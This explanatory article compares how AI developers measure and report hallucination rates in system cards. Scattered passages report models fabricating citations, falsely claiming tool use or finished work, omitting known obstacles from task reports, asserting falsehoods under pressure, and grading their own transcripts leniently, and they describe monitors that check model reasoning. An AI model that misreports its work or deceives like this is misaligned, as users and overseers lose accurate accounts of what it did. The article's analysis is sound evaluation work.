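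|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | o1 | 55% | 20% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% | 63% | 37% |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-4o | – | – | 44% | 52% |
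| GPT-5, August 2025 | o3 | – | – | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | o4-mini | – | – | 24% | 75% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5-thinking | – | – | 55% | 40% |

GPT-4.5 and o1 had almost the same hallucination rate on PersonQA (19% and 20%), though GPT-4.5 answered far more questions correctly. o1 kept its rate down by declining to answer about a quarter of the questions, while GPT-4.5 declined about 3%.

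The April card attracted much more attention because the newer reasoning models did worse. o3 hallucinated on 33% of PersonQA questions, about twice o1's 16%, and o4-mini on 48%. OpenAI said it had expected o4-mini's result, since small models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It said o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more correct claims and more false ones, but that it needed more research to understand the cause.

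The totals are consistent with that explanation. o1 answered 63% of the questions, rightly or wrongly, and o3 answered 92%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. But a larger share of its answers were wrong, 36% compared with 25% for o1. This would be expected if o3 attempted questions that o1 had left unanswered because of low confidence. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives o3 a net score of 26 and o1 a net score of 31, so the extra attempts slightly lowered the net score.

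OpenAI's account does not explain why o3 answered when o1 would have declined. "Why Language Models Hallucinate", the company's September 2025 paper, gives the general explanation that common scoring rules reward guessing, but it does not single out o3's training.

The table also shows that o1's own PersonQA scores changed between the February and April cards. Its accuracy fell from 55% to 47%, and its hallucination rate fell from 20% to 16%. o3's hallucination rate was 13 points higher than o1's February figure and 17 points higher than its April figure. o3 hallucinated more in both comparisons, but differences of a few points between two cards mean little.

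A month after the o3 release, OpenAI launched a public web page for its safety results. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the page's four sections cover hallucinations, harmful content, jailbreaks and instruction hierarchy (whether a model puts its developer's instructions above a user's).

In August 2025 the SimpleQA scores of older models changed again, after OpenAI retested the latest versions of those models. The share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 46% for o3, from 79% to 75% for o4-mini, and from 62% to 52% for GPT-4o. OpenAI compared GPT-5-thinking with the new figures, which made its improvement look smaller. Its share of wrong answers, 40%, was 6 points lower than o3's new figure and 11 points lower than the old one.

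GPT-5-main, which answers without a reasoning step, got 46% of questions right and 47% wrong, compared with 44% right and 52% wrong for GPT-4o. GPT-5-thinking-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, got only 11% right but only 31% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the rest. It therefore had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5-thinking despite having the lowest accuracy.

### Prompts from ChatGPT conversations

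The hallucination section of the GPT-5 card began with a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could browse the web, and a language model that could also search the web identified the factual claims in each response and marked minor and major errors. SimpleQA came last in the section, and PersonQA was no longer included.

OpenAI reported two rates. The claim-level rate, which the card calls the hallucination rate, is the share of all factual claims that contain an error of either kind. The response-level rate is the share of responses with at least one major error. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the card for GPT-5.2, reported the same two rates. OpenAI published that card's rates as charts, and the figures below come from Aigazine, an AI news site.

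| Card | Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
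| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In August, on everyday prompts with search, GPT-5-thinking made 65% fewer false claims than o3, and 78% fewer of its responses contained a major error. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, the two models were only 6 points apart. GPT-5-thinking remembered about as many of these facts as o3, but it was much better at finding good sources and reporting them correctly, which is the main task when answering with search.

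The reliability of the exact error rates depends on the grader. Human checkers independently assessed the claims it had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch errors the checkers had missed. However, this check could not reveal errors in claims that the grader did not extract. Disagreement on a quarter of claims is also large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. The ratio between two models' error rates is more reliable than either rate, because the same grader marked both models.

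OpenAI also ran the GPT-5 reasoning models on LongFact and FActScore prompts, with browsing on and off. GPT-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3 in both settings. The grader was o3, which listed the claims in each response, checked them in batches of ten with its browsing tool and marked each one true, false or unsure. Graders tend to favour their own output, so this choice should have helped o3.

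OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. In the model's card, it added mental health and emotional reliance to the safety tests it runs before every release. GPT-5.1's two factuality rates appear as a comparison in the GPT-5.2 card, and both were worse than GPT-5's. GPT-5.1 was the second model, after o3, to make more errors than the one it replaced, according to OpenAI's own figures.

The size of GPT-5.2's improvement depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Aigazine reported that hallucinations had dropped by roughly 30 to 40 percent, while OpenAI's system card describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The share of responses with a major error was about a third lower than for GPT-5.1 and about a fifth lower than for GPT-5, falling from 7.3% for GPT-5 to 5.8%.

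OpenAI also sorted the prompts into five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in all five. If that rate is a share of claims, as it was in the GPT-5 card, the share of responses containing an error can be much higher. For example, if 0.8% of claims are false and errors fall at random, a response with 20 claims has about a 15% chance of containing at least one error. About one GPT-5.2 Thinking response in 17 contained a major error.

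GPT-5 Thinking appears in both halves of the table. Its share of false claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A more accurate version of the model would have lowered both rates, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grader or how the grader splits a response into claims, perhaps all three. For instance, a grader that lists more trivial claims per response would lower the first rate without changing the second. OpenAI tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 together for the December card, which supports a fall of about a quarter in the share of false claims. Comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with GPT-5's original 4.5% would overstate the fall, putting it at more than 80% in four months.

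The GPT-5.2 card also counts some invented facts as deception. OpenAI used monitors to check the models' private reasoning and answers in large samples of pre-release traffic. The monitors classed 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's traffic as deceptive, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. That category includes made-up facts and citations, answers more confident than the reasoning behind them, and false claims about having used a tool, so the drop does not by itself show that hallucination fell.

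The new model did much worse than GPT-5.1 on the test in which OpenAI removes the images and then asks about them. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, it answered anyway 89% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1. With looser prompts, the figures were 54% and 34%. OpenAI attributes this to the model prioritizing the format over reporting that the image was missing.

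### Conversations that users had flagged

By the time of GPT-5.5, in 2026, OpenAI was using the test of flagged conversations that it later ran on GPT-6 Astra. Its cards call the test "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users", and it works like this:

1. Someone using an earlier ChatGPT model flags a reply as factually wrong. OpenAI removes identifying details and adds the conversation to the test set.
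2. The new model receives the conversation and writes its own reply.
3. A grader looks for any factual error in that reply. The share of replies with at least one is the response-level hallucination rate.
4. The grader also checks whether the reply repeats the particular error that the user had flagged. The share that do is the second metric.

Suppose an old model said that a museum opened in 1987, and the user flagged this because the correct year is 1978. A new model that gives the right year but names the wrong architect fails on the first metric and passes on the second. A model that repeats 1987 fails on both. A model that omits the year and gets everything else right passes on both, so a model can improve on this test by making fewer claims as well as by getting more of them right.

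OpenAI warns that the rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the set includes only conversations that an earlier model got wrong. This selection also affects comparisons between models, which the warning does not cover. A model is at a disadvantage if its own mistakes went into the set, much as GPT-4o was on questions chosen because it had failed them. The second metric is especially affected because it measures whether a new model repeats an old model's mistake, and two equally accurate models will often make different mistakes.

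The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of July 2026, look like what this effect would produce. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. Sol may have corrected many known mistakes, but the slight drop in factual errors matters more to someone who wants to know how often the model will be wrong. OpenAI also found that larger models tended to do better than smaller ones.

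Sol's lower error rate could also reflect shorter replies, which have less room for errors. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, its replies averaged 1,764 characters, compared with 2,313 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI adjusts its health scores for length because longer answers can earn extra marks, but it describes no adjustment for the hallucination results, where shorter answers have the advantage. If Sol's replies to the flagged conversations were also a quarter shorter, that alone could explain a slight drop in the share with any error.

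### Simulating a release

The July card has a second measure, closer to ordinary use, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation. It is meant to estimate how a model will behave in ChatGPT before it is released there. OpenAI had tried early versions in the cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 and described those estimates as experimental.

OpenAI randomly sampled past conversations, without images or audio, between GPT-5.5 and ChatGPT users who let the company use their data. It deleted the last reply in each conversation and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. An automatic judge then labeled the new replies for several kinds of bad behaviour, including two related to factuality, *fabricated facts* and *concealed uncertainty*. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 through the same process and compared the two simulations, so that any artificial feature of the set-up would affect both models alike.

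Concealed uncertainty fell by 10%, and false claims to have finished work fell by about 30%. OpenAI singled out only these changes as apparently significant. It writes that it does not consider "the increases" particularly high-risk, because fabricated facts are very rare overall and the judge for that category is known to be imprecise. The estimated rate of fabricated facts therefore seems to have risen, though the increase may be noise.

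An imprecise judge can badly distort the measured rate of a rare behaviour. If a model fabricated facts in 5 of every 100,000 replies, and the judge wrongly flagged 10 of every 100,000 honest replies, there would be about two false alarms for each real case. A change in the measured rate could then come entirely from a change in the number of false alarms.

OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and comparing the result with what GPT-5.5 had done. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15 or as about 7. This error is much larger than the 10% fall in concealed uncertainty. Comparing one simulation with another removes an unknown part of the error. OpenAI also used a loose significance threshold, which up to one in ten unchanged categories would pass by chance, and did not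 correct for the number of categories tested. These problems make the 10% fall weak evidence of a real change. OpenAI also could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the method too much.

Even a precise simulation of this kind would miss most hallucinations. OpenAI's judge looks for misaligned behaviour in the model's reasoning, where concealed uncertainty can appear as a doubt that the answer leaves out. When a model is confident in a false date, its reasoning contains no such doubt for the judge to find. The simulation is therefore better at measuring a model's honesty than its accuracy.

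### August 2026 and after

In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model for quick answers. Earlier that year, the company had reported that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*).

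The replacements were new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Their card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), used three sets of prompts: fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. For each set, it reported the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one error of any size. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards, the response-level rate counted only major errors.

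Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's were over 60% lower on the high-stakes questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI again warns that none of the rates represent ordinary use. This time the warning includes the first set, because it contains only conversations where facts matter most.

The July and August results for GPT-5.6 Sol come from two different models with the same name, which OpenAI compared with different predecessors. The July model, which stayed in the coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. The August model made 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI also ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in use, because most people use ChatGPT that way, while the July card plots results across a range of settings.

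GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has the best result so far on the flagged conversations. According to OpenAI, its replies contain far fewer mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol's and repeat the flagged ones significantly less often, with the largest gains when it answers quickly with little reasoning. This is better evidence of progress than Sol's result in July because the overall error rate also clearly improved. The launch post also gives scores on an "Internal hallucination benchmark", 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its text describes only a test of false claims about the model's own capabilities.

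OpenAI also notes in the launch post that it uses "GPT-5.6 Sol" there to mean the version in Codex, ChatGPT Work and the API, which differs slightly from the one in ordinary ChatGPT. If the name means the same thing in the system card, the comparison there is with the July model. It would then not show how much someone who had been using the August model in ChatGPT gained by switching to Astra.

OpenAI kept using the flagged conversations as its hallucination test for two releases in October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents one, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents the other, GPT-6.1 Terra.

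The main finding about truthfulness for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, is that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on a task. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reports both results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", about obstacles that stopped a model from doing its work. A report that omits a failed step can mislead without containing a false sentence, so a hallucination rate would not count it. Mowshowitz, a blogger, expects alignment tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign of decline.

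### Which figures can be compared

Figures for two models are comparable when OpenAI tested both at the same time, on the same prompts and with the same grader. In practice, this limits comparisons to figures from the same system card.

| Models tested together | Test | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | TruthfulQA and an internal test | Off |
| GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 | PersonQA and SimpleQA | Off |
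| o1, o3, o4-mini | PersonQA and SimpleQA | Off |
| GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 models | SimpleQA | Off |
| GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5-main, GPT-5-thinking | ChatGPT prompts | On |
| o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 reasoning models | LongFact and FActScore prompts | On and off |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Thinking | ChatGPT prompts | On in the five-area result |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Flagged conversations | Not specified |
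| GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna (August) | Three prompt sets | Not specified |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Flagged conversations | Not specified |

The rows do not form a single series, even though many share a model with the next one, because the same model's results can change from one card to another. Between cards, o1's accuracy on PersonQA fell by 8 points, o3's on SimpleQA rose by 5, and GPT-5's share of false claims fell by three quarters. OpenAI similarly says that readers should generally not compare scores on its disallowed content tests across cards, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing.

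Percentage reductions are just as hard to combine across releases. GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol had an error rate about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. Together, these reductions would imply a fall of about 81% within a few months. That figure is valid only if OpenAI used the same prompts, the same grader and the same version of GPT-5.5 Instant in both comparisons, and it updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and again in June.

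SimpleQA gives the longest comparison on a fixed set of questions. In the August 2025 card, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, got 52% of the questions wrong, and GPT-5-thinking got 40% wrong. OpenAI left SimpleQA out of the hallucination sections of its cards for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so its cards contain no later SimpleQA figure.

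## Factuality figures in releases from Anthropic, Google and other developers

OpenAI usually publishes error rates. Google has mostly published the share of questions that its models answer correctly, while Anthropic now subtracts wrong answers from right ones to score its models. Meta gave no factuality figure with its main 2025 models, and DeepSeek moved from testing what its models remember to testing how well they search.

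### Claude 2.1 and Claude 3

In November 2023, Anthropic announced that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0. The comparison used a large set of difficult factual questions that Anthropic had compiled to target known weaknesses of language models. The scoring separated wrong claims from admissions of uncertainty, so naming Montero as Bolivia's fifth most populous city counted as a wrong claim, but answering "I don't know" did not.

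Anthropic said that Claude 2.1 was much more likely than its predecessor to decline a question instead of answering it wrongly. The halving of false statements is therefore real, but it does not show that the model could answer more questions correctly. Anthropic also reported that, on long documents, Claude 2.1 gave 30% fewer incorrect answers and was three to four times less likely to conclude wrongly that a document supported a claim.

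The model card for Claude 3, from March 2024, separated knowledge from caution by counting correct, incorrect and unsure answers. It describes three internal tests:

- *100Q-Hard* has 100 obscure questions written by people, such as why the grocery shop Berkeley Bowl has that name.
- *Easy-Medium QA* has about 60 simpler questions, such as who created Esperanto and when. Anthropic used it to check that its models weren't declining questions they could easily answer.
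- *Multi-factual* has questions with several parts, such as when Harvey Mudd College was founded, who paid for it and when classes began.

An answer counted as incorrect if it contradicted anything in the reference answer, and as unsure only if it answered no part of the question and contradicted nothing. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in its family, got 46.5% of 100Q-Hard right, almost twice Claude 2.1's share, and gave fewer wrong answers. On Multi-factual, it got 62.8% right, compared with 43.8% for Claude 2.1, and gave about half as many wrong answers.

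A rise in right answers with a fall in wrong ones is stronger evidence of progress than the Claude 2.1 result, because a model cannot achieve both just by abstaining more. But Anthropic had chosen the 100Q-Hard questions to draw dubious answers from the Claude 2 models, which put Claude 2.1 at a disadvantage. The set also has only 100 questions, so a score near 46% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The test can therefore detect a near doubling but not the smaller differences usual between releases.

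### The honesty tests in Anthropic's 2026 cards

Anthropic reported factual tests in the core capabilities chapter of the Claude 3 card, but by 2026 it was reporting them with its tests of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists tests for factual hallucinations, invented inputs, questions with false premises and giving in to pressure. According to the summary, Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every honesty measure.

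A false-premise test uses questions that assume something false. If a user asks what year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, any year is wrong, and a good reply points out that she won two. SimpleQA and similar tests don't measure this kind of error because all their questions have an answer.

For questions in several languages, Anthropic has used ECLeKTic, a test from Google researchers. They took 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages and translated each into the other 11. A model passes only if it answers correctly in both the original language and the translation. A model that answers correctly in Indonesian but wrongly in Hebrew can't use in Hebrew a fact it can give in Indonesian, and an English-only test would miss this problem.

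Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a narrower set of tests. Its "Honesty and hallucinations" section measures factual recall only with Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test. Anthropic used the public part of the question set and gave the model no web search.

The same section includes MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The tester establishes what the model believes, then pressures it to state the opposite, through a user or the developer's instructions. The score is the share of 904 prompts on which the model doesn't contradict its belief. Mythos 5.1 scored lower than any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. When its instructions called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its private reasoning, it recognised that the claims were false but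 treated the requests as harmless. A test of factual recall would not catch this, since the model knows the truth. MASK has a different limitation, because a model that believes a falsehood can repeat it under pressure and still pass.

Anthropic measures *input hallucination* in a separate automated audit. The term covers misreporting the contents of a file, the output of a tool or what the user said earlier. Two AI investigators each work through about 2,100 scenarios with the model. The audit scores how frequent or severe a behaviour is on a scale with a maximum of 10, not as a percentage of false statements. Mythos 5.1 invented inputs significantly less than earlier models and was less likely to say that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

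Based on this audit, Anthropic writes that the model "hallucinates less than previously released models". The model also gave more wrong answers than Mythos 5 on AA-Omniscience, according to results reported twelve pages later. Both statements are correct because the audit covers errors about the conversation, while AA-Omniscience covers errors about the world.

Anthropic also checked whether Claude grades its own work leniently. It had Claude grade transcripts of bad behaviour, sometimes telling it that Claude had written them and sometimes that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 clearly favoured the transcripts attributed to Claude, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10.

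### Fewer abstentions in Claude Mythos 5.1

Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, or 57 on the scale from −100 to 100. It scored slightly below Mythos 5, by less than the margin of error, and above all other Claude models, including Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

Since the net score barely changed, Mythos 5.1 must have added about as many wrong answers as correct ones, so only about half of the additional answers were right. Its other answers were much more reliable. A net score of 57 means that correct answers exceed wrong ones by 57 per 100 questions, which is possible only if at least 78% of the answers given are right.

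One would expect this pattern if Mythos 5 abstained mainly when its confidence was low and Mythos 5.1 attempted more of those questions. The totals can't confirm this, because the models may also differ on questions both attempted.

These invented figures show how much the choice of measure matters in such a case. Out of 100 questions, the cautious model gets 64 right, gets 6 wrong and abstains on 30. The bolder model gets 68 right, gets 11 wrong and abstains on 21.

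| Measure | Cautious model | Bolder model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% | 68% |
| Wrong share of all questions | 6% | 11% |
| Wrong share of answers given | 9% | 14% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | 17% | 34% |
| Net score | 58 | 57 |

The bolder model gives four more correct answers and five more wrong ones. This is a good trade for someone who can easily check an answer, such as a programmer who will run the suggested code anyway, but a bad one for someone who will act on the answer without checking. If each wrong answer loses nine points instead of one, the cautious model scores 10 and the bolder one −31.

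Anthropic published both the net score and the breakdown, so readers can apply their own penalty. The result applies most directly to Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access. Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, is the same model with stricter safeguards, which can switch a conversation to an older model. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 took over blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 took over blocked requests about biology and AI research. Someone asking about these subjects may therefore get answers from a model with a lower net score.

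The score of 57 is also not comparable with the 67 that Claude Fable 5.2 later scored on Artificial Analysis' own leaderboard, because Anthropic used only the public questions and Artificial Analysis released a new version of the test between the two results.

### Google's figures from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 3

Google's first Gemini report, *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (December 2023), has a section on factuality. Google compared Gemini Pro with a version that had not received extra training on factuality, and gave neither version access to search. It used three sets of prompts:

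| Prompts | Measure | Without the training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about facts | Responses with an inaccuracy, according to human fact-checkers | About 8% | Under 4% |
| Requests to use a supplied source | Responses that the source supports | About 40% | About 60% |
| Questions with no valid answer | Responses that admit this | 0% | About 70% |

Most release documents compare a new model with an older one that differs in size, data and training. Google changed only the factuality training, so its results are good evidence that this training reduced errors. They don't show how Gemini compared with other companies' models. Some of the fall in inaccurate responses may also have come from hedging, since the last row shows that the training made the model much more likely to hedge, and Google gave no abstention rate for the factual questions.

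From December 2024, Google included public factuality tests in the tables of scores that it published with new models.

| Model | Date | Factuality scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | December 2024 | FACTS Grounding 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | FACTS Grounding 87.8%, SimpleQA 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | FACTS Benchmark Suite 70.5%, SimpleQA Verified 72.1% |

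Only the two FACTS Grounding scores come from the same test. Gemini 3 Pro's 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified can, however, be compared with other scores in its launch table: 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34.9% for GPT-5.1 and 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google had released that test two months earlier, and Haas and colleagues had already found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on it.

These scores are percentages of questions answered correctly. Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer 27.9% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, but the launch table didn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so its hallucination rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 27.9% of all questions. The low scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could likewise reflect wrong answers, frequent abstention or both.

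Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro's "error rate" was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the search part of the FACTS suite and 35% lower on the memory part. Cheng and colleagues report that accuracy on the search part rose from 63.9% to 83.8%, so the share of responses that were not correct fell from 36.1% to 16.2%, the same 55% drop. Google therefore counted abstentions as errors, whereas OpenAI's hallucination rate on SimpleQA counts only invented answers.

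### Google's 2026 model cards

Google DeepMind's model cards *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), from February, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), from May, have no factuality test in their results tables. The Gemini 3.1 Pro table covers academic reasoning, coding, tool use, images, languages and long documents. Both cards refer readers to a separate web page for additional benchmarks. Some of the tests in the tables require factual knowledge, such as the science questions in GPQA Diamond, but these are multiple-choice and the table shows only the percentage answered correctly.

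The cards' safety tables compare a new model with an older one on content safety, the tone of its refusals and how often it refuses without good reason. They don't measure factual errors in general, but content safety does cover one kind of false statement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus among the things Gemini should not produce, alongside hate speech and dangerous content. A model could therefore fail a safety test for recommending a discredited cancer treatment, but not for giving the wrong year for a battle.

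The Gemini 3 Pro card lists hallucinations as a general limitation of such models but gives no rate. Later cards often refer to earlier ones for limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers them to the 3.5 Flash card, and that card refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card. Someone reading about Gemini 3.7 Flash, the August 2026 model, could have to open four cards to see everything Google wrote about its limitations.

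Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. The frontier safety chapters of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, but not ordinary factual mistakes.

Outside testers supplied the hallucination results that accompanied the Gemini 4 launches. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's higher overall score partly to fewer hallucinations. Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October, and reports of its results conflicted. Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) reported a higher hallucination rate than Argon's on a test of factual knowledge, while the headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon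 AI model* (2026) called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranks Carbon first on AA-Omniscience. A model can lead on that test's net score despite a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor's if it also answers more questions correctly.

Google had not published a model card for Carbon by early November, when only selected cybersecurity teams could use the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list, which has entries as recent as 5 November, includes a card for Argon but not for Carbon.

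### Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba

Meta's model card for Llama 4, a family of open models released in April 2025, has no factuality or hallucination score. It reports results on knowledge, reasoning, coding, images and long texts, and warns that the models may produce inaccurate responses. Meta's July 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes an earlier effort to reduce hallucination. Researchers wrote questions from the model's training data, found the ones it consistently answered wrongly, and trained it to decline them. The paper's description of this method doesn't include a measure of how much it reduced hallucination.

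xAI, the maker of Grok, published a SimpleQA score of 43.6% with Grok 3 in February 2025. With Grok 4.1 that November it published error rates instead. On a sample of real requests for information, the hallucination rate fell from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast to 4.22% for Grok 4.1. On biographies it fell from 9.89% to 2.97%. Both models had web search and answered without a reasoning step.

xAI labelled the biography result "FActScore", but the original FActScore counts supported claims, so higher is better. A reader who didn't notice that xAI had reversed the scale would take 2.97% for a disastrous result. xAI also chose Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model built for speed, as the baseline. The results therefore don't show how much more accurate Grok 4.1 was than the full Grok 4.

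The model card for Grok 4.1 reported a dishonesty rate of 49% on MASK with reasoning enabled, up from 43% for Grok 4. Like Claude Mythos 5.1, Grok 4.1 made fewer errors of one kind but was less honest under pressure, according to their developers.

DeepSeek's releases in 2025 show how much search changes a score. The company published these SimpleQA results for its open models:

| Model | Published | Web search | Correct |
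|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Off | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | Off | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | August 2025 | On | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | On | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | On | 97.1% |

DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 27.8% on SimpleQA without search and 92.3% with it. From August, the company listed SimpleQA with its tests of search and tool use, so the later scores measure how well a model finds facts rather than whether it remembers them. At a score of 97%, some of the remaining failures probably come from errors in the answer key.

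DeepSeek also announced in May that R1-0528 hallucinated 45% to 50% less than R1 when rewriting, summarising or answering questions about a text. Its SimpleQA accuracy was two points lower than R1's. The two results don't conflict, because SimpleQA tests factual recall rather than faithfulness to a supplied text.

In its paper on the original R1, DeepSeek explained a lower factuality score by abstention, which developers rarely do. R1 answered 63.7% of a Chinese version of SimpleQA correctly, compared with 68.0% for the older DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek said safety training had made R1 refuse some of the questions, and that the model could score over 70% without that training.

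Alibaba, which makes the open Qwen models, published the largest jump. Its Qwen3-235B-A22B, released in April 2025, scored 12.2% on SimpleQA without reasoning. An updated version of the same size scored 54.3% in July, as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Alibaba attributed the gain to much better coverage of obscure knowledge in many languages. Further training can add facts to a model of fixed size, but a gain of 42 points in three months could also occur if the test's public questions, or close variants, had entered the training data. We can't tell which happened from the score alone. Alibaba reported only the share of correct answers, so we also can't tell whether the share of wrong ones fell.

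### Where each developer places its scores

| Developer and release | Where the scores appear | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | Safety evaluations | Mostly errors |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 (2024) | Core capabilities | Correct, incorrect and unsure answers |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Alignment assessment | Net score, with a breakdown |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Table of capability scores | Correct answers |
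| xAI, Grok 4.1 (2025) | Launch post, with MASK in the model card | Errors, and dishonesty under pressure |
| DeepSeek, V3.1 (2025) | Tests of search | Correct answers |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 update (2025) | Tests of knowledge | Correct answers |
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | None | None |

The section of a release where a developer reports factuality mostly matches what the developer counts. Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba list factuality among capabilities and report how many questions a model answers correctly, which helps customers compare products. OpenAI treats false statements as a safety problem, so it reports how often they occur. Anthropic's alignment assessment tests whether the model behaves as the company intends, including whether it abstains when it lacks the answer, so abstentions must be counted separately.

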